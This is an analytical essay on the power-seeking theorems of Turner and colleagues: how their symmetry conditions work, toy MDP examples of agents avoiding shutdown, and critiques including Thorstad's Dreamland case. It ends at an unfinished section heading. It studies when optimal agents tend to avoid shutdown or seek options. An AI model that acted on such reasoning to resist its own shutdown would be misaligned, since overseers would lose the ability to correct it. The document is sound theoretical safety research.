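# The symmetry requirement in power-seeking theorems and how often real environments meet it

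## What do the power-seeking theorems say?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions are best across a wide range of goals. They grew out of the instrumental convergence thesis, an older conjecture in AI safety. According to this thesis, a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open, are useful for almost any final goal, so capable agents with very different goals would tend to pursue them.

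Steve Omohundro argued for a version of this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in general form in 2012. The usual example, from Marvin Minsky, is a machine that turns the planet into computers to improve its chances of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell suspected that stories like this project human drives onto machines that have no reason to share them. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists four papers that try to settle the matter with proofs, the earliest from 2015.

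The symmetry requirement comes from one of the four. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) set out to prove which features of an environment make it optimal, for most goals, to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) posted the first of several versions. Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the paper grew out of his earlier work on agents that were penalized whenever they changed their own ability to pursue some randomly generated goals. These agents also stopped wrecking things that their designers cared about, although the penalty contained no information about those things. Turner could not formally explain why the ability to reach one goal should go together with the ability to reach another, and he wrote the paper to find out what in the structure of the world links them.

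### A robot at a junction

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has states, actions, and dynamics, which are the fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the goal. In the theorems, the dynamics stay the same while the reward function varies.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, it enters a dock, which leads only to a state called *off*. If it goes right, it enters a hall, from which it can enter room A or room B. *Off*, room A and room B are terminal states, which means that once the robot enters one, it stays there and collects that state's reward at every later step. Researchers often model shutdown as a terminal state.

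A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. From the junction, the agent can go left to *off*, right to room A, or right to room B. Which option is optimal depends on the rewards and on the discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the agent values later reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts 0.9 times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much, and so on. An agent with γ near 1 is farsighted.

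A visit distribution gives the discounted time a policy spends in each state. At γ = 0.9, the robot that goes left has an entry of 1 for the junction, 0.9 for the dock and 8.1 for *off* (0.81 + 0.729 + ...). The robot that goes right and into room A has 1 for the junction, 0.9 for the hall and 8.1 for room A. The value of a policy is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. Two policies with the same visit distribution are therefore equally good under every reward function, so the set of visit distributions available from a state includes every option that matters there. There are three visit distributions available from the junction, two from the hall and one from *off*.

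The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by averaging. For a state $s$,

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best value obtainable from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and the average runs over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and has no control over that first reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

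Now suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. At *off* the agent has no choice. If the reward there is $r$, the total value is $r/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting $r$ leaves $r\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ gives $r$. The average of $r$ is 1/2, so the POWER of *off* is 1/2. At the hall, the same steps give the larger of two rewards, since the agent will enter the room with the higher reward. The chance that both rewards lie below $x$ is $x^2$, so the larger one has a mean of 2/3, which is the hall's POWER. Neither value depends on $\gamma$.

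States with more restricted choices have intermediate POWER. Turner and colleagues compute the case of a state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state from which it must immediately return. The first state's POWER is $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from 2/3 for a shortsighted agent to 7/12 for a farsighted one, because the agent can occupy the neighbouring state only every other step, even when that state is better.

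POWER is defined for states, so the paper compares actions by their optimality probability, the chance that a given action is optimal over the same kind of distribution. When γ is near 0, the robot compares only the two possible next states, dock and hall, and going right is optimal with probability 1/2. When γ is near 1, almost everything depends on where the robot ends up. Two of the three endings lie to the right, so the probability rises to 2/3.

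An action can lead to a state with more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for the second. For most reward functions, going to the more powerful state is a detour. So "most goals make it optimal to seek power" is a substantive claim that is false in some environments.

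### What "most" means

The calculations so far all assume one distribution over reward functions, and another distribution can give different results. If the distribution puts all its probability on a reward function that rewards only *off*, then going left is certain to be optimal, and *off* has the highest POWER of any state. What optimal agents tend to do therefore seems to depend on what one already believes about their goals.

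The theorems get around this by counting reward functions. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting which states get which rewards. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give an example with three possible endings to a game of Pac-Man: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives to eat either a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways.

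| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Four of the six arrangements make survival optimal, and two make immediate death optimal. Any three different values would give the same split, because the highest value is assigned to the ghost in a third of the arrangements.

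In the 2021 theorems, a statement holds for "most" reward functions when, within *every* orbit, at least as many members strictly favour it as strictly oppose it. Ties count for neither side. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" in one respect, because an even split passes, and so does an orbit made up entirely of ties, such as that of a reward function that gives every state the same reward, which is the only member of its orbit. In the robot's world, which has six states, a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for a single state and 0 for the rest has an orbit of six. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the three members that reward the hall, room A or room B favour going right, the two that reward the dock or *off* favour going left, and the one that rewards the junction is indifferent, so this orbit meets the condition for going right.

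In another respect the definition is much stronger than a claim about one distribution. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, and the majority has to hold in every orbit. A weaker theorem, true of half of all reward functions taken together, would allow a family of goals in which nearly every member and every rearrangement accepts shutdown. The orbit version rules this out. It also extends to distributions over reward functions: whatever one believes about an agent's goal, at least half of the permuted versions of that belief fit the theorem or are neutral. The uniform distribution used above is a special case. Permuting the states does not change it, so it is the only member of its orbit and must fit the theorem or be neutral. The earliest versions of the paper could handle only distributions with this symmetry.

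The count does not give the probability that anybody will choose a particular goal. Turner and colleagues say that they weigh all members of an orbit equally, and that people may be much more likely to specify some than others. If the robot's designers give *off* the highest reward 95 times out of 100, a farsighted robot will shut itself down at least 95 times out of 100, and the theorem about orbits will still be true. They reply that good orbit members may be hard to specify even for people who are trying. That may well be right, but it is a claim about designers, which the mathematics neither supports nor undermines. Each majority also applies to only one choice. The reward functions that favour keeping options open at one choice need not be the ones that favour it at the next, so a series of such results does not imply that any single reward function favours it throughout.

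Turner has considerably changed his view of how far the results apply. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the early theorems. He called the account correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic description of what reward functions do in training. He does not dispute the proofs, which concern optimal policies, but he questions whether an optimal policy for a reward function is a good model of a trained system.

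### The symmetry, and what its absence means

In these theorems, an environmental symmetry is a relabelling of states that turns everything the agent could do after one action into something it could do after another. In the robot's world, one such relabelling swaps the dock with the hall and *off* with room A. It turns the course "junction, dock, *off* for ever" into "junction, hall, room A for ever", which the robot can follow by going right. The new course spends as much discounted time in each relabelled state as the old course spent in the original state. Going right also gives the robot the extra option of room B.

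Turner and colleagues require the relabelling to be an involution, meaning it either swaps states in pairs or leaves them in place. When an involution maps one set of options exactly onto part of another, the larger set "contains a copy" of the smaller. The whole world need not be symmetric, and the robot's is not, since nothing on the left corresponds to room B. If the larger set contains a copy, applying the same swap to the rewards turns every reward function that strictly favours left into one that strictly favours right, so those favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right.

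According to the published abstract, such symmetries "are sufficient" for the tendency, which does not mean they are necessary. We can see the difference if we remove the dock from the robot's world, so that going left leads straight to *off*. At γ = 0.9, a robot that goes left then spends 9 units of discounted time in *off*, while a robot that goes right can spend at most 8.1 in any one room. No relabelling can match 9 with 8.1, so the exact symmetry is gone and the theorems no longer guarantee a majority at this discount rate.

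Has the tendency gone too? With independent uniform rewards it has not: a direct calculation gives going right a probability of 1/2 + γ/6 of being optimal, which is 0.65 at γ = 0.9. But the stronger claim about orbits does fail. Distribute the rewards 1, 0.995, 0.91, 0 and 0 over the five remaining states. Of the 60 distinct arrangements, 32 favour going left at γ = 0.9 and 28 favour going right, because reaching a good ending one step sooner can outweigh reaching a slightly better one later. (An agent that cares only about the long-run average ignores the missing step, and for it the swap of *off* with room A still does the job.)

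So a missing symmetry is not evidence about whether most goals favour accepting shutdown or resisting it. That has to be settled another way, such as by direct calculation, which is feasible for five states but infeasible for a realistic environment. The theorems are attractive because they replace the computation of countless optimal policies with a check on the structure of the environment, and that advantage is lost where the check fails.

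Turner and colleagues write in their abstract that the symmetries exist in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed, but in the body of the paper they call the symmetries needed for their any-discount results "hard-to-satisfy". They also acknowledge that irregular randomness in the dynamics can keep sets of options from matching, and they leave "almost similar" sets to future work. It is therefore an open question how much of the conclusion, if any, holds under near-symmetry. A related question is how the majority of reward functions that favor power-seeking would change if a few transition probabilities shifted slightly in an exactly symmetric environment.

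## What must match when only the long-run average reward counts?

When we removed the dock from the robot's world, the exact symmetry failed because the robot could reach *off* one step sooner than any room. That one-step difference matters less the more farsighted the agent is, and not at all at γ = 1. Turner and colleagues prove their most widely applicable results for this limit.

The entries of a visit distribution grow without bound as γ approaches 1, so they have to be rescaled. Multiplying each entry by 1 − γ makes them add up to 1, and each then gives a share of the agent's discounted time. For the robot that goes straight to *off*, the shares are 0.1 for the junction and 0.9 for *off* at γ = 0.9, and 0.01 and 0.99 at γ = 0.99. For the robot that passes through the hall into room A, the room's share is 0.81 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.98 at γ = 0.99. Both final states approach a share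 of 1. The vector of these limiting shares is a recurrent state distribution (RSD), and the RSDs available from a state $s$ are

$$\text{RSD}(s)=\left\{\lim_{\gamma\to 1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)\;\middle|\;\pi\in\Pi\right\},$$

where $\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$ is the visit distribution of policy $\pi$ starting from $s$, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies. The junction has three RSDs, each with a 1 for *off*, room A or room B and 0 everywhere else. A robot that alternated for ever between two rooms would have 1/2 for each.

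A policy is average-optimal if, from every state, it leads to an RSD with the highest possible average reward. Rewards along the way don't count, so the robot would cross a thousand low-reward corridors to settle in a room whose reward was only 0.001 higher than the nearest room's. This is an odd way to value time, but it means the routes to two endings no longer have to match.

### Swapping one permanent state for another

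Turner and colleagues prove one result about POWER at γ = 1 and another about where average-optimal agents end up. Both apply the earlier "contains a copy" relation to RSDs.

Proposition 6.12 of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" compares the POWER of two states, $s$ and $s'$. If RSD($s$) contains a copy of the non-dominated RSDs of $s'$, then for most distributions over reward functions, $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ at γ = 1. An RSD is non-dominated if it is strictly best for at least one reward function. If a robot can stay in either of two rooms, alternating between them earns the mean of their rewards, which is never more than the better room offers, so the RSD for alternating needs no counterpart in RSD($s$). In the robot's world, swapping *off* with room A turns *off*'s only RSD into one of the hall's two. The hall therefore tends to have more POWER, however long it takes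 to get from the hall to the room.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, $D$ and $D'$, available from the same state. It requires that $D$ contain a copy of $D'$ and that the RSDs in these two sets share no states with any non-dominated RSD outside them. Under these conditions, for most reward functions, average-optimal agents favour $D$ over $D'$ or the comparison is neutral. If $D$ also has a non-dominated RSD outside the copy, the reverse claim, with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, is false.

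The theorem becomes easy to use when the endings are permanent states, meaning states where some action keeps the agent in place with certainty. Every terminal state is permanent, and so is a room where the robot may idle but which it could also leave. The RSD of an agent that settles in such a state is a single 1 among zeros. Any two vectors of this kind match, because swapping the two states turns one vector into the other. The states need not lie at the same distance or have similar surroundings. In a deterministic environment, then, shutdown has a counterpart as soon as the agent can reach one other state where it can stay for ever. (Randomness can spoil this, because an agent that reaches a room only with probability 0.9 does not have that single 1.)

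By Corollary 6.14, if an agent can settle in a given permanent state and in at least one other, ending up outside the given state is average-optimal for most reward functions, where "most" again allows even splits and ties. If the agent can also settle in a third permanent state, the reverse claim is false. The condition about shared states holds automatically because $D$ consists of every RSD except the given one, so nothing is left outside the comparison.

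This restores the result that failed at γ = 0.9 for the robot without its dock. With three different rewards on *off*, room A and room B, four of the six arrangements favour going right, as in the table of Pac-Man endings. The orbit that split 32 to 28 in favour of going left at γ = 0.9 splits 40 to 20 in favour of going right when the robot is average-optimal.

The corollary applies to room A as well as to *off*, so most goals also favour ending up somewhere other than room A. It concerns only where the agent stays. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to idle on that spot for ever, but they may well cross it. A terminal state is different because an agent that enters it stays there, so a tendency not to end up there is also a tendency not to enter.

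### How many copies, how strong a tendency

A single swap, or involution, guarantees only an even split. Turner and colleagues asked whether an environment with a million suitable involutions would have a stronger tendency than an environment with one, and left the question open.

Turner and Tadepalli say that it would, provided that the involutions produce separate copies. They define $D$ as containing $n$ copies of $D'$ if there are $n$ involutions, each of which maps $D'$ onto its own part of $D$ and leaves the other copies fixed. The robot example has two copies of *off*, because one involution swaps *off* with room A and leaves room B fixed, and another swaps *off* with room B and leaves room A fixed. Different involutions can produce the same copy. For example, one that swaps *off* with room A and also swaps the junction with the hall still maps *off* to room A, so it does not add a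 copy.

The general rule has the same form as Theorem 6.13. If $D$ contains $n$ copies of $D'$, and neither set shares states with the non-dominated RSDs outside them, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many members strictly favour $D$ as strictly favour $D'$. So at least $n/(n+1)$ of each orbit favours $D$ or is neutral.

The proof works by counting reward functions, and is easiest to see with permanent states. If a reward function makes *off* strictly the best ending, swapping the reward of *off* with that of each of the $n$ other states in turn gives $n$ new reward functions, each with a different best ending. Two different starting functions can never produce the same new function, because repeating the swap recovers the original. So each reward function that favors shutdown can be matched with $n$ that favor other endings, without counting any of those twice.

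In Turner and Tadepalli's toy case, shutdown is one of four permanent states. The earlier theorem guaranteed that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least half of the reward functions in each orbit. Treating the other three states as copies of shutdown raises this to at least three quarters. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that immediate death in Pac-Man is average-optimal for perhaps only one in a million reward functions.

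The rule also covers groups. If $k$ permanent states are compared with $nk$ others, the ratio is at least $n$ to 1. The guarantee is weaker when the numbers do not divide evenly. With two permanent states against three, it is only 1 to 1, although a direct count with five different rewards gives 3 to 2. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but do not prove, a fractional version that would cover such cases for sets of RSDs in general.

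### Why shared states cause trouble

The theorem is false without the requirement that the compared sets share no states with the remaining options. Suppose a robot stands in a lobby, where it cannot stay. It can enter *off*, which is terminal, or a workshop, where it can either stay or go back to the lobby. In the long run, it can remain in *off*, remain in the workshop, or alternate between the workshop and the lobby. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, these three courses compare as follows.

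| Off | Workshop | Lobby | Best long-run course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 | off |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | off |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | stay in workshop |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | off |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | stay in workshop |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | alternate |

*Off* and the workshop are both permanent, so swapping them matches their RSDs. Yet *off* wins three times and staying in the workshop only twice. This happens because the alternating course also passes through the workshop and competes with staying there. The swap would turn it into a course that alternates between the lobby and *off*, which the robot cannot follow. Grouping the alternating course with staying in the workshop makes the count three to three, an even split that Corollary 6.14 permits when there is only one copy.

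Overlap also complicates the step from endings to actions. It is present in the small environment described earlier, where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and that result depends on it. Adding a porch to the robot's world gives the same numbers. From the junction, the robot can now enter the hall directly or go to the porch, where it can stay forever or continue into the hall. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the robot can get the best of three endings from the porch, for a POWER of 3/4, and the best of two from the hall, for a POWER of 2/3.

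But a robot whose best ending is room A gains nothing by going to the porch first, because it would reach room A one step later and spend that step somewhere worse. A farsighted robot goes to the porch only when the porch itself has the highest reward, which happens with probability 1/3. Theorem 6.13 holds in this world, but it only compares ending up in "the porch, room A or room B" with ending up in "room A or room B". Since both sides include the two rooms, we can't use this comparison to predict which way the robot will turn.

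Turner and colleagues therefore restrict their claims about actions to what they call a fork in the road, where two actions lead to disjoint sets of RSDs and one set contains a copy of the other. The action leading to the larger set then tends to be both average-optimal and POWER-seeking. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, though they do not count them.

One critic objected in an online discussion that this leaves out a lot. The critic said the theorems may not apply wherever the agent can move in cycles (other than staying in a terminal state), and do not apply in states where it can take a reversible action. Turner replied with the criterion of disjoint sets and agreed that the paper needed to explain it better.

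The objection is largely right about when we can compare actions. If the agent can undo an action, it can come back and take the other one, so everything the other action makes available is still available after the first. The two sets overlap and there is no fork. But even when actions can't be undone, most goals may not favor keeping POWER. Suppose five rooms stand in a row, each with a door to the next that can't be opened from the far side, and the agent can stay in any of them. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, POWER falls from 5/6 in the first room to 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and finally 1/2. From the first room, though, the best room lies ahead with probability 4/5, so for most goals the agent does best to move on and give up POWER. Corollary 6.14 still holds here, since only one goal in five takes the agent all the way to the last room.

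I do not think reversible actions are much of a threat to the conclusion about shutdown, however.

Shutdown is the one action that the agent cannot undo, and Corollary 6.14 covers it without requiring a fork. Reversible actions also change POWER little. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. That is at most 0.01 for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, and zero at γ = 1.

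The critic also pointed to cycles of different lengths, and here requiring an exact match does exclude cases where the tendency is obvious. Suppose that going left makes the robot alternate forever between two rooms, while going right lets it settle in any of ten others. The RSD on the left has two entries of 1/2. Each non-dominated RSD on the right is a single 1, so if the robot cannot alternate between any of those ten rooms, no permutation produces a match and Theorem 6.13 does not apply. But the mean of two rewards can beat the best of ten only if one of the two is the highest of all twelve. If all twelve rewards are different, that happens in one sixth of their arrangements, so going right is better in at least five sixths.

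### What the limit costs

All these results are about γ = 1, whereas an agent that discounts later reward has γ below 1. But Turner and colleagues prove in Lemma 5.3 that POWER changes continuously with γ, up to and including γ = 1. So if an action leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 under some distribution of reward functions, it also does so at every discount rate close enough to 1.

The paper has no such result for optimality and leaves the link between average optimality and optimality at γ near 1 to future work. Part of the link is already in its appendix. For any single reward function, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as γ rises from 0 to 1, so it stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the reward function. In the world without the dock, suppose *off* has a reward of 0.995, room A has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward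 of 0. The robot goes left until γ exceeds 0.995. If the two rewards are closer together, the switch happens at a higher γ.

No single discount rate below 1 is high enough for every orbit. At γ = 0.99, the rewards 1, 0.99995, 0.991, 0 and 0 give the earlier 32 to 28 split in favour of going left, and similar rewards do the same at any other rate below 1. But in any orbit where all five rewards differ, two thirds of the members favour going right once γ is close enough to 1 for that orbit.

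These awkward orbits arise only when rewards are very close together, and they have little probability under a spread-out distribution. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that going right is optimal is 0.665 at γ = 0.99, close to its limit of 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

The porch example has a gap that does not shrink in this way. Going to the porch is always optimal for long-run average reward, since the robot can still reach every ending from there and the lost step does not affect the average. For a discounted agent, the lost step always counts against the porch, and the probability that the porch is optimal tends to 1/3 as γ approaches 1.

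## How often do realistic environments have these symmetries?

Turner and colleagues make broader claims for their results about long-run average reward, which require a much looser symmetry than their results for every discount rate. They say the average-reward results apply to "many finite structured environments common to RL" (reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards). They also concede that "randomly generated MDPs are unlikely to satisfy our sufficient conditions for POWER-seeking tendencies".

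They expect more symmetry in structured environments because space tends to be regular and states tend to split into separate factors. A robot's state might consist of which room it is in, where in the room it stands, and whether the lamp is on. If only the room changes, the structure of the robot's options often stays the same, so the options in one room are a copy of those in another.

### Environments drawn at random

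Suppose we draw the transition probabilities for every action in every state from a continuous distribution. With probability one, every action then has some chance of leading to every state, so no action keeps the agent in place with certainty. There are therefore no permanent states, and Corollary 6.14 does not apply.

Proposition 6.9, the paper's main result about actions at every discount rate, does not apply either. It compares two actions available in the same state and requires that the options available after one action include a copy of those available after the other. It also requires that the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action. If every action can lead to any state, no state is reachable through only one action, so this second requirement is not met.

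The match would also fail, because it requires a relabelling of the states that turns one policy's RSD into the other's. If the policies take different actions in the hall, slightly changing the probabilities of one of those actions changes only the RSD of the policy that takes it. A match between them would therefore be a coincidence between continuous quantities, which has probability zero. The probability of finding any match is still zero, because there are only finitely many policies and relabellings (five states allow 120 permutations, of which 26 are involutions).

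The exception is nested options, where one set of options lies inside another. Each option in the smaller set then matches itself in the larger one, so no coincidence is needed. The long-run options in this random world are an extreme case of nesting. The agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, so every state offers exactly the same RSDs. All states therefore have the same POWER at γ = 1, and the agent cannot gain POWER by moving between them.

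The answer is different for environments in which each state has two actions, each leading with certainty to a state picked at random. With 100 states, there are on average about two where the agent can stay put. Only about one such environment in a hundred has a terminal state, where both actions lead back to the same state. In a large environment, the agent can reach about 80% of all states from a typical starting point. The states reachable through one action therefore overlap heavily with those reachable through the other, so Proposition 6.9 again does not apply. But Corollary 6.14 needs only two reachable states where the agent can stay put, and a rough calculation puts the chance of that at a little under one half. Where the corollary applies, it shows that most goals do not favour staying in one particular state, which does not amount to a result about shutdown.

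The probability-zero argument does not apply to structured environments, because their probabilities are not independent draws. A wall, for example, stops the robot every time. If two doors are of the same make, a modeller will probably give them the same chance of jamming, and the options behind them will then match, whatever that chance is. In a real building, one door might jam on 1.0% of attempts and the other on 1.1%. If a jam only delays the robot, it doesn't change where the robot can settle, so the options still match in the long run, but they no longer match at every discount rate. An exact match at every discount rate is therefore often a simplification in the model.

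### Symmetric networks

Graph theory has a well-known parallel. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that almost all graphs have no symmetry. As the number of nodes grows, the share of graphs whose node labels can be rearranged without changing the graph tends to zero.

In a random graph of 50 nodes, where a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked, swapping two given nodes leaves the graph unchanged only if each of the other 48 nodes is linked to both or to neither. The probability of this is 1 in 2 to the power 48. There are 1,225 pairs of nodes, so the chance that at least one swap leaves the graph unchanged is about four in a trillion.

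Ben MacArthur and colleagues reported in 2008 that many real networks are richly symmetric, unlike classical random graphs. Symmetry can arise when two nodes each have a single link, to the same hub, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

Neither finding is an estimate of how often the power-seeking theorems apply, because both concern symmetries of a whole graph, while the theorems need only a copy of one set of options inside another. In the robot's original world, the only relabelling that leaves the whole world unchanged, apart from the one that moves nothing, swaps room A with room B, which has no bearing on whether to go left or right. The relabelling that matters for that choice pairs *off* with room A, and it is not a symmetry of the whole world.

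A world can also be perfectly symmetric and give no tendency. In a standard reinforcement learning task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the physics is the same in mirror image. In a finite version that kept this symmetry, the options after a push to the left and the options after a push to the right would be copies of each other. With the pole upright and the cart in the centre, exactly as many members of each orbit would strictly favour one push as the other. That even split satisfies the definition of "most" in both directions. A robot with one weak motor would break the mirror symmetry, but it could still have a shutdown state and several other places to stop, which is all that Corollary 6.14 needs in a deterministic world.

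### Three rooms, a vase and some games

Turner and colleagues support their claim about structured environments with examples, such as a robot that can move reliably around three similar rooms. The robot's position is a room number and a place within that room, so its RSDs fall into three similar groups, and Theorem 6.13 applies to them.

The match is exact if the robot can stand still anywhere, because every place is then a permanent state. The second and third rooms contain two separate copies of the first, so by Turner and Tadepalli's counting rule at least two thirds of every orbit favours settling outside the first room or is neutral. The regularity hardly matters for this robot, since any two permanent states match.

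Regularity matters more for a robot that must choose one room and patrol it forever. If two of the rooms have circuits of four tiles and the third has a circuit of five, the cycles don't match. Theorem 6.13 then cannot compare patrolling the third room with patrolling one of the other two, even though the four-tile rooms outnumber the five-tile room.

The vase example is less secure. In it, a robot moves through a room that contains a vase. Turner and colleagues write that Proposition 6.9 "suggests" that optimal policies tend not to break the vase, because breaking it would strictly reduce the available options. Turner has explained that they used "suggests" because the conditions of the more general lemma he has in mind may not hold, depending on the details of the dynamics. He thought the argument might narrowly fail to apply to a simple grid version, but that it would work if the robot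 could move the vase without breaking it.

A room with a breakable vase can miss the symmetry requirement narrowly. Suppose the room is three tiles square, the vase is on the middle tile, and a robot can stand still on any tile it can enter. While the vase is intact, the robot can stand on eight tiles. It has to break the vase to enter the ninth, and can then stand on all nine (assuming the pieces disappear). This gives eight permanent states with an intact vase and nine with a broken one. If all 17 rewards differ, the best state has a broken vase in 9 of every 17 arrangements of the rewards, so breaking the vase is average-optimal for a slim majority of goals.

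Turner and colleagues are still right that breaking the vase reduces the robot's options. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, breaking it lowers the robot's POWER from 17/18 to 9/10. But as in the row of one-way rooms, most goals provide a reason to give up the extra options.

If the robot can move the vase to any free tile, there are 72 ways to place the robot and an intact vase on different tiles, but only nine states with a broken vase. The 72 states make up eight copies of the nine, so goals that favour keeping the vase intact outnumber the others by at least eight to one. But if the pieces stay where they fall and the robot can roll over them, there are 81 broken arrangements, and the majority of goals again favours breaking the vase. The direction of the majority therefore depends on rules that a picture of the room would not show.

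SafeLife, a game on a grid of living and dead cells, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The agent can irreversibly destroy green patterns of cells. Turner proposed a relabelling that swaps the states reachable after destroying a pattern with those reachable after sparing it, but again said only that the lemma suggests a tendency to spare any given pattern. As in the vase example, the two sets of states overlap because an agent that spares a pattern now can usually destroy it later. Turner also expected most optimal policies to destroy at least one pattern, which is compatible with a tendency to spare any given one. A policy that spared each of ten patterns with an independent probability of 0.9 would spare all ten only about 35% of the time.

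Tic-tac-toe meets the symmetry requirement exactly, as long as the opponent always gives the same reply to the same board. Each finished board is a terminal state, and marks are never removed, so a board that ends the game now cannot also be reached through a longer game. Turner's example compares moves that lose at once with moves that keep the game going. If a move that continues the game leaves three different final boards within reach, Theorem 6.13 applies, and by the counting rule the average-optimal choice favours those three boards over the immediate ending at least three times as often as the reverse. The same count applies if the immediate ending is a win, because the theorem does not assume that winning is desirable.

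Pac-Man is the example for which Turner and colleagues claim a proof. A ghost stands to the player's left, so going left means immediate death. Each game-over screen shows the final position and counts as its own terminal state, so this death is one of very many possible endings. By going in other directions, the player can reach thousands of RSDs that are unreachable by going left. By Corollary 6.14, average-optimal policies therefore tend not to go left. Even if only 999 other permanent endings were reachable, at most one in every 1,000 members of an orbit could strictly favour the immediate death. The proof assumes that ghosts follow fixed rules, so that the player's moves determine how the game goes, and does not cover ghosts that move at random.

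Many of the other endings are also deaths, on another square or a few moves later. Turning right may be better under some goals only because it leads to a death somewhere else. The corollary shows only that avoiding this particular death is better under most goals.

### From examples to the real world

The proved cases are deterministic, and in them the agent ends up in a state that never changes again. Few real environments are like that. In an office, for example, clocks keep running and people come and go even when a robot stands still.

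Suppose the hour of the day is the only thing that changes while a robot stands still. The robot then cycles through 24 states forever and spends 1/24 of its time in each. If the model also tracks the hour while the robot is off, shutdown consists of 24 states with the same shares, and swapping the states hour by hour matches standing still with shutdown. But if the model represents shutdown as a single terminal state, that state's share is 1. No relabelling can match a single share of 1 with 24 shares of 1/24, so Corollary 6.14 no longer applies, however many places the robot has to stand.

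Turner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "many real-world environments" have symmetries that produce power-seeking incentives. They base this on the examples and do not report how many environments in a benchmark set meet the conditions of Proposition 6.9 or Theorem 6.13. They also caution that many real tasks are partially observable (the agent cannot see the full state), whereas their proofs assume that it can.

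Turner put the claim more loosely in an informal account of the results, writing that not all environments have the right symmetries, but "most ones we think about seem to". This is plausible as a description of the examples researchers think about, which are board games and grid worlds built with identical squares and clear endings. But these are a poor sample of the environments where anyone would deploy a capable agent, and the vase example shows that even a grid world can narrowly fail to meet the conditions.

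In 2024 Turner added a note saying he no longer endorsed that account. He still considered its technical explanations correct but thought its speculation seemed wrong, such as a remark about the prevalence of deceptive alignment, the hypothesis that an AI system might behave well only to avoid modification. The note does not mention the remark about symmetries, so it is unclear whether he would still defend it.

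Thorstad's 2024 working paper observes that most of the examples in the power-seeking paper are abstract or involve simple computer games. It does not estimate how common the symmetries are. Thorstad objects that the argument counts states, and that shutdown is disfavored partly because the model usually represents it as a single state.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) develops this objection with an example called Dreamland. Thorstad starts from an environment in which the agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down, then replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in the network to any other in one step, but it can never leave the network. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. The theorem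 for every discount rate then implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland over entering either room.

In the robot's world, we could replace *off* with ten such states and have the dock lead to all of them. There would then be ten permanent states to the left and two to the right. For an average-optimal robot, goals that favour going left would outnumber goals that favour going right by at least five to one, whereas goals favouring left were in the minority before the change.

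Thorstad uses this to pose a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy remedy, which is to tell their agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them alike, they give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

The reply about similar states seems right, but it relies on an assumption about which goals an agent might have, and Turner and colleagues designed the orbit count to avoid assumptions of that kind. Suppose every goal gives all ten dream states the same reward. There are then only three values to arrange, one for Dreamland and one for each room. When the three differ, a room has the highest value in four of the six arrangements, as in the comparison with *off*. The old tendency therefore returns, but it no longer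 follows from the theorem, because most members of a typical orbit give the dream states different values.

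## Does the symmetry depend on how states are described?

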